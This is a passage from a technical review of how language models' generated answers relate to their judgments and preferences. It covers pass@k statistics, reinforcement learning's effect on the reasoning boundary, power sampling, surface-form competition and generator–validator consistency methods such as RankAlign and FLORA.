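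A mixture of up to five noisy rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single one, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied widely. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.89, which is so close to the cap of five that the true number is uncertain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between related choices could look like a mixture, and that no independent evidence yet confirms that the models contain separate rankings.

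Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models, including GPT-5.2, choose the worse of two moral violations. They avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the two options directly. Seven moral principles give 21 pairs, and each model judged six sets of these pairs in both orders, for a total of 60 complete sets of choices across the five models.

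In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles matched the more probable choice in every pair. Random choices on 21 pairs would form a consistent ranking only about 0.24% of the time. But when Wasson and colleagues required every choice to have a probability of at least 90%, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. A mixture of fixed rankings fitted only 13 sets.

The test for a mixture is much stricter than the test for a single preference, so the figures of 36 and 13 don't show that a single preference explains the models better. For example, a model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only 70% of the time, passes the test for a single ranking but fails the test for any mixture of fixed rankings. The result is evidence against speakers who always follow a fixed ranking, but not against the noisy rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

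Swapping the two options changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging each model's 12 sets of choices hid these changes. The averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, with almost the same ranking in each. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can therefore create a ranking that no single set of choices contains. It can also reveal a real ranking by cancelling a position effect, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found after averaging over option orders could be real or a product of the averaging.

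In *Utility Engineering*, coherence rose with model size. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether this coherence carries over to related choices. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when it compares both with the same alternative. The table gives the share of comparisons in which this always held.

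| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These scores are hard to interpret as absolute measures of coherence. A drop from 50% to 48% between two versions counts as a failure, while an outcome that beats the alternative in all seven versions passes even though it barely tests coherence. Comparing models is more informative, and the medium-sized model was the most coherent. Reasoning improved coherence at every model size. It may reduce noise in an existing preference, or the written reasons may commit the model to a preference it did not have before, as writing the object in a hidden note would commit it to that object in twenty questions.

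Even a stable ranking of outcomes may have little influence outside the choices that reveal it. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was the best. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons against work done for one it ranked low, about the rate expected by chance. Directly urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work. The rankings thus predict further choices of the same kind but do not act as incentives.

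### Whether factual answers are different

Most of these tests concern values, where there may be no right answer for a model to store. But two of the tasks from Chawla and colleagues were factual, and some models needed several rankings there as well. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver 41st among 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two others that together accounted for 41% of its choices. Both Gemma models had a single ranking of the cities, and Qwen 3.6 35B nearly did. Whether a model has a preferred answer therefore depends on the model and the question, and is much more doubtful for Denver's rank in DeepSeek than for a sum such as 7+8.

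The speaker-mixture account also does not easily explain right answers that almost never appear. If only some of a model's speakers know an answer, sampling should produce it about as often as those speakers appear. In the recall experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, some right answers did not appear in 1,000 samples, yet a probe ranked them first once they were among the candidates. The informed speakers would have to be extremely rare when the question is asked without candidate answers. A defender can say that listing the answer makes those speakers more likely to appear, but that is hard to distinguish from saying that the model stores the answer and recognises it.

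Researchers could test this account by describing the same speaker, such as an examiner who knows the subject, in both the question prompt and the judging prompt. If the model generates answers it judges wrong because the two prompts lead it to imitate different speakers, it should do so less often when the speakers match. If the rate doesn't change, a difference in speakers is probably not the cause.

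## What it shows when pass@k exceeds pass@1

Models often solve far more problems with many attempts than with one. But pass@k depends only on how probable the right answer is, not on how probable each alternative is. The gap therefore can't confirm the decoding view's prediction that the right answer was more probable than any alternative and sampling happened to miss it.

### Computing pass@k

For a benchmark of N problems, pass@k is the average of the single-problem formula, where pᵢ is the chance that one sample solves problem i:

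pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k], summed over the problems i = 1, …, N.

Pass@1 is then the average of the pᵢ. It does not determine pass@k, because the formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. One has p = 0.5 on every problem, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. The other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is still 50%. The first model's pass@10 is higher because its successes are spread more evenly over the problems, not because it has more hidden knowledge.

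In practice, researchers have to estimate p from n samples, of which c are right. Putting c/n into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues pointed out. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. Their unbiased estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no right answer. With ten samples and one right answer, half of all sets of five include the right one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simpler method gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

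The n samples must be independent attempts at the whole problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns against counting the unit tests of one program as separate attempts. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed, but counting each test as an attempt would give it a pass@5 of 97.6%.

Greedy accuracy is not a substitute for pass@1. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so it scores 0 or 1 on any one problem, however likely a sampled answer is to be correct. If every question has a one-token answer and the right one has a probability of 0.6, greedy accuracy is 100% and pass@1 is 60%. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong answer has 0.6, greedy accuracy is 0% and pass@1 is 40%. Comparing greedy accuracy with pass@k therefore mixes the effect of switching to random sampling with the effect of taking more samples.

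### Why one right sample is weak evidence

A program that picks uniformly at random among four options, without reading the question, has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. Guessing inflates pass@k in the same way on any benchmark with few possible answers, so pass@k results on these benchmarks need a guessing baseline at the same k.

A right answer can also appear regularly in samples when a wrong answer is clearly more likely. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer has probability 0.7. The table compares the chance that at least one sample is right with the chance that most samples are right.

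| Samples | At least one right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 11 | 98% | 8% |

With more samples, the right answer becomes nearly certain to appear but also nearly certain to lose the vote. Now suppose that the right answer still has a probability of 0.3, but the other 0.7 is divided among fourteen wrong answers with 0.05 each. The right answer is now six times as probable as any wrong one and would win most votes. Pass@k, the chance of at least one right sample, is the same in both cases, although the model favours the wrong answer in the first and the right answer in the second.

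Pass@k exceeds pass@1 whenever p, the probability that a single sample is correct, lies strictly between 0 and 1 on at least one problem. The gap rules out the right answer always being absent from the output distribution, as it nearly was for the facts that never appeared in 1,000 samples. It does not show which answer is most likely.

### Coverage in repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) popularized repeated sampling as a way to solve more problems with a model. They tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. The model resolved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time resolved 43%. The share of problems solved often grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples.

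The probability of success must have varied enormously from issue to issue, because 44% of issues remained unresolved after 250 samples. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being resolved per sample, thirty samples would have resolved more than 99% of them. An issue that the model resolves in 0.3% of attempts has a 53% chance of being resolved at least once in 250 samples. Guessing is unlikely to produce code that passes a test suite, so the model could evidently write these fixes. But a fix that appears once in several hundred attempts is probably not the one the model produces most often, unless each distinct wrong fix is even rarer.

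### What reinforcement learning does to the gap

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If this training only shifts probability towards answers the model could already give, sampling the original model enough times should also find those answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on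 the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes right answers easier to sample without teaching new ways of reasoning.

A base model can overtake the trained model at k = 256 by solving problems on which it is right 1% of the time. The pass@k curves therefore don't support the decoding view's claim that the base model already had the answers and training only made it produce them. Another part of the study does support that claim, because on two competition problems the base model assigned relatively high probability per token to the trained model's responses.

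In mathematics, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model that can narrow the range would do better. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one sample contained correct reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the same was true of five of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing can explain very little in programming, where the results followed the same pattern as in mathematics.

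*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that a sample should count only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. It applies this stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a trained version of it on five mathematics benchmarks. The base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, so ordinary pass@k overstated its reasoning ability. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, checked the reasoning. It makes mistakes, but checking each sample several times and combining the results under different rules makes this less of a concern.

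The two findings are compatible. A base model may produce many lucky answers and still reason correctly once in a few hundred attempts. Either way, the hand-checked problems give little support to the claim that the model favoured the right answer. They were chosen because the model solved them less than 5% of the time, so the right answer could be the most common only if every wrong answer appeared even less often.

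Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, examined which problems a model stops solving after this training. Zhou trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. On Omni-MATH competition problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about the size of the variation between training runs. But on problems that the base model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of samples, pass@256 fell by 39 points.

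Zhou attributes the loss to how rarely the model produces a right answer to these problems during training. With eight attempts per problem and p = 0.01, 92% of the groups contain no success, so they can't reinforce the right answer. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model's outputs less varied, and the rare right answer can vanish before training reinforces it. Keeping the model close to its base distribution on such problems removed most of the loss, as this explanation predicts. The size of the loss is less certain than where it occurs, because the paper reports about 654 lost problems in this group but only about 201 in a table that appears to cover all groups.

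Here, making the outputs less varied tended to remove rare right answers. If those answers had been the model's most likely ones, and sampling had missed them only by chance, less variation should have made them appear more often.

### Greedy errors that a few samples correct

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, recorded each model's greedy answer separately from eight random samples. They call a failure recovered if the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sample is right. On two multiple-choice logic tests, recovered failures made up about a quarter of the test set for Llama-3.1-8B, under a tenth for Mistral-7B and about 2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

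Dividing these shares by each model's greedy error rate gives the fraction of errors that sampling recovered. Llama's greedy answers were wrong on about half of the questions, so the samples recovered roughly half of its errors. Qwen's were wrong on about 30%, so the samples recovered well under a tenth. With four options, eight uniformly random guesses per question would recover 90%. Qwen therefore repeated a wrong answer in nearly all its samples on most of the questions it got wrong. A low sampling temperature could exaggerate this repetition, but we would expect the opposite pattern if greedy decoding were missing an answer that the model favours.

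Liu and colleagues then trained each model on one correct sample for each recovered failure. This raised Llama's greedy accuracy on the LogiQA test from 50.3% to 62.6%. The same amount of training on a random mix of solved and recovered problems raised it to 60.3%. Qwen, which had few recovered failures to learn from, barely improved.

How often the right answer appears among the samples seems to matter much more than whether it appears at all. Failures that the first sample corrected made up only about a quarter of Llama's training set but produced three fifths to four fifths of its gain. A problem that one random sample solves is likely to have a fairly high p, so the right answer was probably close to the top in these cases. Failures not corrected until the fifth to eighth sample added no clear gain. When Liu and colleagues filled the training set with failures chosen regardless of whether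 any sample had solved them, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with recovered failures.

The training also corrected errors on questions that all eight samples had got wrong. It therefore can't have worked only by promoting answers the model had ranked just below the top, so its success isn't a clean measure of what the model favoured beforehand.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

The best case for the decoding view comes from a method that changes neither the model nor the question. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from what they call the power distribution. It raises the probability of each complete text x to a power α above 1 and rescales:

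π(x) = P(x)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of P(x)^α over all possible texts.

With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. This resembles sampling at temperature 1/α, but temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, without regard to what can follow it. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) calls this the difference between local and global sharpening. The two can have opposite effects, as in the earlier example of a large city in California.

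| Answer | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| San Francisco | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| San Diego | 27% | 26% | 14% |

"San" is the more probable first token, so a low temperature raises its probability and makes "Los Angeles" rarer. The power distribution instead raises the probability of the most probable whole answer. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where a more probable token can lead to many mediocre continuations while a less probable token leads to a single good continuation.

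Nobody can compute Z, because it runs over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only ratios of probabilities are available:

1. The model extends its text by a block of 192 tokens, sampling at a low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
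3. The algorithm compares the new version x′ with the old version x, and accepts x′ with probability min{1, [P(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [P(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}. Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Z would appear above and below the line, so it cancels.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

This procedure would sample exactly from the power distribution if it ran long enough. As used, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows single-answer accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The last column shows the same model's accuracy after reinforcement learning.

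| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning for the Qwen models and beat it for Phi. On programming problems, it beat reinforcement learning for all three models, although the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics for training. Power sampling also kept the answers varied, with a pass@k on MATH500 at least as high as the base model's.

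Unlike a high pass@k, these gains are in the accuracy of a single answer, and they come from using only the model's own probabilities, with no checker to pick the right sample. The gains show that plain sampling at temperature 1 often misses right answers that those probabilities could have identified. Chain-of-thought decoding led to a similar conclusion, but it relied on the model's confidence at the end of a response.

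However, lowering the temperature accounts for between 63% and 77% of the improvement over plain sampling. A low temperature removes most of the improbable tokens that plain sampling draws over a long text. This effect of decoding matters for anyone who samples at temperature 1, but it is less relevant to greedy decoding, which doesn't draw bad tokens at random. The remaining improvement, 3 to 8 points on MATH500, requires whole-text sharpening.

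### What the sharpening is really selecting

Several papers kept the same target distribution and made sampling faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an estimate of how good each token's continuations are. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial texts in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a weakly sharpened process, which explores, alongside a strongly sharpened one and lets them swap texts.

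Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers they examined don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. They behave like a search that keeps whichever text is most probable, almost regardless of α. A much simpler search did nearly as well. It generates sixteen texts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most probable. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it reached 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone.

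This result is by itself consistent with the decoding view, which recommends searching for probable texts. Problems appear when the search gets closer to its target. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution directly, the Qwen base model collapsed into very short outputs, much as exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty one. Power sampling avoids this partly because it doesn't fully match the power distribution.

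Their comparison of selection rules supports the same conclusion. They drew several low-temperature samples from the base model and kept the one with the highest total probability. This scored 62.6%, no better than a single low-temperature sample. Correcting for length raised the score to 67.2%. The instruction-tuned Qwen model, which has learned when to stop, did benefit from matching the target, going from 75.4% at a low temperature to 78.4%. For Phi, matching the target worked less well than Power-SMC. So high probability is a useful sign of a right answer within limits that depend on the model.

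Sharpening whole texts can also make a wrong answer the most likely one. Suppose three different solutions lead to the right answer with a probability of 0.15 each, one solution leads to a wrong answer with a probability of 0.30, and the rest is spread over improbable texts. The right answer starts ahead, with a total of 0.45, but with α = 4 the single wrong solution gets about 84% of the probability. Whether the model favours the right answer therefore depends on whether we compare answers or texts. This is the same problem as with surface forms, except that an answer's probability is split among lines of reasoning instead of spellings.

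Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that this happens in practice. They measured the total probability of right solutions and the right answer's margin over the strongest wrong answer. In a representative case, sharpening with α = 4 raised the typical probability of a right solution from 0.433 to 0.464, but the typical margin fell from 0.132 to −0.072 because the strongest wrong answer gained more than the right one.

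To test the effect on voting, Yang and colleagues drew eight samples per problem and weighted each vote as the power distribution would. Accuracy fell in all six of their tests on mathematics and physics, and in seven of nine tests overall. The worst case was a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on competition mathematics, which dropped from 34.1% with equal votes to 15.7%. A single random sample scored 21.5%, so for this model, weighting votes by the probability of the whole text was worse than picking one sample at random. With only eight samples, one very probable text can outweigh all the others, so these figures describe an extreme form of sharpening. They still show that moving probability towards right answers does not necessarily make the right answer the most probable one.

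### Comparing an answer with its strongest rival

To infer that a model favoured an answer and sampling missed it, researchers need the margin for each problem. For the judgment–generation gap, the relevant answer is the endorsed one, e, which need not be correct:

margin = P(e | q) − max P(a | q), taken over all answers a other than e.

If the margin is positive but the model gave a different answer, decoding failed to pick the model's most probable answer. If the margin is negative, the model gives the highest probability to an answer that it rejects when asked to judge, and better decoding would produce that answer more reliably. In the example about the third president, the margin for Jefferson is −0.2, even though ten samples almost always include Jefferson.

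Pass@k can't be converted into this margin, because it counts correct answers instead of endorsed ones and doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. The models in the experiments on reinforcement learning and power sampling weren't asked to judge candidate answers. The margin that Yang and colleagues report comes closest, but it is for the correct answer, not the endorsed one, and an average over problems can be positive even if the margin is negative on many of them.

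To measure this properly, researchers would draw samples at temperature 1 without a top-p cutoff, since other settings alter the probabilities being measured. Yue and colleagues, for instance, sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, so their curves describe that modified distribution. Researchers would also have to count answers with the same meaning as one answer and group programs by what they do. They would then use a separate set of prompts, with the candidates in shuffled order, to establish which answer the model endorses.

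When two answers have similar probabilities, it takes many samples to tell which is more likely. If the endorsed answer has a probability of 0.35 and the most likely alternative has 0.30, the standard error of the measured margin is about 0.08 with 100 samples, which is larger than the true margin of 0.05. With 1,000 samples the standard error is about 0.025, just small enough to tell the two apart. For a larger margin, such as 0.5 against 0.2, 100 samples are enough.

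## Whether log-probabilities reveal what a model prefers

Log-probability scoring computes the probability of each answer directly, so researchers can compare an endorsed answer with its most likely alternative without drawing a thousand samples. The values are exact but hard to interpret. An answer may have a low probability because the model would reject it, or only because people rarely word it that way.

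### Competition between wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, so "puddle" may get the highest score. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

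Their correction divides out how common a wording is:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt).

The neutral prompt is just a phrase such as "the answer is:", without the question. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which the correction penalises for being common.

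To check that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions. One asks why a bar closed, and the options are that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. In the reversed version, the model reads each reason first, and the researchers score the words "the bar closed" after it. Because they score the same words for every option, the options can't compete for probability. In the original order, "it was 3:30AM" had a log-probability of about −20 and "it was 3 AM" about −16, although both are equally good reasons. In the reversed order, both scored about −12.

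But reversing the questions hardly changed accuracy. Across the four GPT-3 models, the accuracy of plain probability scoring changed by between −1.6 and +1.0 points, while the correction raised it by 1.2 to 6.0 points. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have cancelled out a real gain. This is possible, so the test doesn't show how much competition lowers accuracy.

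Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can't matter. It cannot change which option wins if the probability outside the list is smaller than the lead of the top option:

1 − (total probability of the options) < P(top option) − P(runner-up).

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, the puddle's total would be only 0.45. If the two options instead had 0.02 and 0.05, other wordings of them within the remaining 0.93 could easily reverse the ranking, though we can't tell from these numbers whether they would.

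Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices that instruction-tuned models made on three datasets. But listing the options did not always improve accuracy, and two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 Curie, did substantially worse with them listed. For the models that did better, dividing by the neutral probability generally lowered accuracy.

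Competition between wordings is therefore a poor explanation when a tuned model chooses from a list. The limit is less useful for free answers, because the prompt lists no options and much of the probability may lie elsewhere. For short factual answers, though, the earlier results on concept mass at the first token suggest that large tuned models usually concentrate probability on one wording.

### Expecting the two scores to correlate

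Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared two scores for each of many candidate answers, including ones the model would rarely write. One score comes from the model as a generator, when it answers freely, and the other from the model as a validator, when it replies yes or no to a proposed answer. The researchers expected the two scores to correlate if the model is consistent. Both scores are log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token for the generator and the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no" for the validator.

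In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the probability of a continuation did not always match the model's answer to a direct question. Its most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it replied "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It agreed that poodles are mammals, yet gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

The correlation was 0.76 on questions like these. Much of it came from both scores separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation was 0.55 among the right answers alone and 0.45 among the wrong ones. It was only 0.19 for TriviaQA, where all the candidates were right.

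Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues then trained models so that the validator ranked answers in the same order as the generator. This raised the correlations by 32 points on average, and from 0.19 to 0.57 for Gemma on TriviaQA. But the share of right TriviaQA answers that Gemma accepted fell from 64% to 40%. Its own answers also got worse, with the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer (1 if that answer always ranks first) falling from 0.53 to 0.10. Gemma's result shows that a model can become more consistent while getting worse at both tasks. The two Llama models kept most of their accuracy as generators.

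The poodle example also shows a flaw in the requirement. "Dog" is the natural way to finish the sentence, and a model that knows poodles are both dogs and mammals should accept both words but usually write "dog". *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of *RankAlign*'s four authors, revises the requirement for this reason. It gives the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are equally correct, though it would be odd to expect a model to write both equally often. The same applies to questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a noble gas.

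### What consistent scores would look like

The revised requirement comes from a theorem about an idealised agent that never gives an answer it believes is wrong. The proof takes five steps.

1. The agent is unsure which answers are valid. Let P(S) be the probability it gives to S being the complete set of valid answers. It judges an answer y valid with probability V(y) = Σ P(S), summed over the sets S that contain y.
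2. When someone asks for a correct answer, the agent draws a set S with probability P(S) and picks y from it with probability g(y | S). It never picks y from a set that lacks y, so it writes y with probability G(y) = Σ P(S) × g(y | S), summed over the same sets as before.
3. Dividing G(y) by V(y) gives the average chance of picking y when y is valid. If we call this average ḡ(y), then G(y) = V(y) × ḡ(y).
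4. When someone asks for an incorrect answer, the agent picks only from outside S. Let w̄(y) be the average chance of picking y when y is not valid. The agent then writes y with probability W(y) = (1 − V(y)) × w̄(y).
5. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 4 and rearranging gives

V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = [G(y) / W(y)] × r(y), where r(y) = w̄(y) / ḡ(y).

The left side is the validator's odds that the answer is right. The right side divides the generator's probability of the answer by its probability of the same answer when the prompt asks for a wrong one. A common word is likely under both prompts, so the effect of its frequency tends to cancel out. The residual r measures how much of that effect does not cancel. The theorem requires V(y) to be strictly between 0 and 1.

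Suppose the validator gives helium a 0.99 probability of being a noble gas, and gives the same probability to oganesson, a very rare synthetic element. The agent names helium 60% of the time when helium is valid, but names oganesson only 0.1% of the time when oganesson is valid. The table shows what follows if r is 1.

| | Helium | Oganesson |
|---|---|---|
| Judged valid, V | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of naming it when valid, ḡ | 0.6 | 0.001 |
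| Written as a correct answer, G | 0.594 | 0.00099 |
| Written as an incorrect answer, W | 0.006 | 0.00001 |
| Corrected ratio, G / W | 99 | 99 |

The raw probabilities differ by a factor of 600, but both corrected ratios are 99, which matches the validator's odds of 0.99 to 0.01. A model can therefore, without inconsistency, rate an answer as almost certainly correct even if it almost never writes that answer.

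### When the residual is not 1

The residual, r, is 1 if the agent is as likely to name an answer as correct when it is valid as to name it as incorrect when it is invalid. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues argue that this roughly holds if both choices depend on how common the answer is, and if the answer's validity doesn't affect how common it is. They acknowledge that nobody can measure r even in fairly simple cases.

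An r of 1 is implausible for helium, because it would mean that an agent that believed helium wasn't a noble gas would still name it 60% of the time when asked for something that isn't a noble gas. Oxygen, nitrogen and many other substances would also be correct answers, so 5% seems more realistic. At 5%, r is one twelfth and the corrected ratio is 1,188, while the validator's odds are still 99.

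This is harmless if r is the same for every candidate, because all the ratios then rise together and keep their order. If the chance of naming oganesson also fell to a twelfth, its ratio would be 1,188 too. But if that chance only halved, the ratio would be 198, and helium would look six times better than oganesson even though the validator rates them equally. This could easily happen, since people who want a wrong answer may choose a typical mistake or something absurd, neither of which need be common among right answers.

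Language models also differ from the agent in the theorem. They may not hold a single coherent set of beliefs about which answers are valid, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues accept. They are also seldom trained to give wrong answers on request. Prompting a model for a wrong answer may therefore give a poor estimate of W.

### What frequency cannot excuse

The theorem has a consequence that doesn't depend on r. Since ḡ is an average of probabilities, it can't exceed 1, so step 3 implies

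G(y) ≤ V(y).

A consistent agent can endorse an answer that it rarely writes, but it can't often write an answer that it thinks is probably wrong. Word frequency can therefore explain the poodle example, but not a model that regularly writes an answer and then confidently rejects it. For example, if a model writes "Adams" with probability 0.5 and its validator gives Adams a 0.1 chance of being right, no assumption about word frequency can reconcile the two probabilities.

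An inconsistency is even harder to explain away when a question has one right answer and one way to write it. Each possible set of valid answers then contains a single string, which the agent must pick if it draws that set, so ḡ is 1, and G and V are equal. In the earlier example about the third president, the model wrote "Adams" with probability 0.5 and "Jefferson" with 0.3, and each name had only one form. A consistent agent with those probabilities would also judge Adams more likely to be right. The model's choice of Jefferson from a list is therefore an inconsistency that a frequency correction can't remove.

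The validator's scores can be inconsistent too. In the bus example from the recall experiments, the model gave BMW a P(True) of 0.941 and Volvo 0.926. Unless the model treats both companies as makers of the bus, these probabilities should add up to at most 1, so no pattern of generation could be consistent with both.

These tests compare probabilities directly, so they need accurate values of both G and V. The published work on the theorem mostly tests a weaker claim, that the corrected scores rank answers roughly as the verdicts do.

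### How much of the gap remains after correction

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues tried two corrections on models they had not yet trained. One subtracts the response's log-probability when the model is prompted for an incorrect answer, as the theorem suggests. The other subtracts its log-probability with no prompt at all, which takes less compute and is similar to Holtzman and colleagues' correction. The table shows the correlation between each score and the validator's log-odds, for Gemma-4-31B on programs and Gemma-2-9B on the other tasks.

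| Task | Raw score | Corrected with no prompt | Corrected with a wrong-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Python programs | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Naming members of a category | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

In the paper's figures, subtracting the unprompted log-probability lowered the correlation for programs, although the text reports that both corrections helped throughout. Both corrections improved the ranking of right responses above wrong ones on every task. On the instruction task, a right response outscored a wrong one 58% of the time with raw scores and 81% with the better correction.

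One instruction asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. An email with too few placeholders fails the instruction but can still get a high raw score because it is short, generic and close to the wording of the request. For this prompt, the correction alone changed the correlation from −0.24 to 0.64.

The researchers then trained the generator to rank responses as the validator does, which reverses *RankAlign*'s main method. Their method, FLORA, also trains on responses labelled right or wrong. It raised the correlation for the Gemma models to 0.63 on instructions, 0.76 on programs and 0.74 on categories. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the best results on the same tasks were 0.45, 0.69 and 0.69. The validators did not get noticeably worse on these tasks, though Gemma's did on TriviaQA.

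The correction explains only part of the improvement. Removing it from training, while still applying it when scoring, lowered the correlation by 16 points on programs but by less than 2 on the other two tasks. On categories, the older *RankAlign* objective did about as well as FLORA once the researchers corrected its scores in the same way.

The programming results may also overstate the benefit. The researchers changed the variable names in all the correct solutions to capital letters to create programs that were right but unlikely. This meant that the raw scores partly reflected how rare the names were. The models may also have learned to identify correct solutions by their capitalised names. That would explain why ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled examples raised the chance that Qwen scored a right program above a wrong one from 66% to 94%, higher than FLORA's 89%.

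The two scores still disagree considerably after training. Their correlations range from 0.45 to 0.76, and squaring these gives a rough measure of the variation they share, between 20% and 58%. Some of the remaining variation may come from noise or from differences in r, so it is not all evidence of inconsistent knowledge. The correlations also cover both right and wrong responses, so they partly reflect the fact that each score is fairly accurate, as in *RankAlign*.

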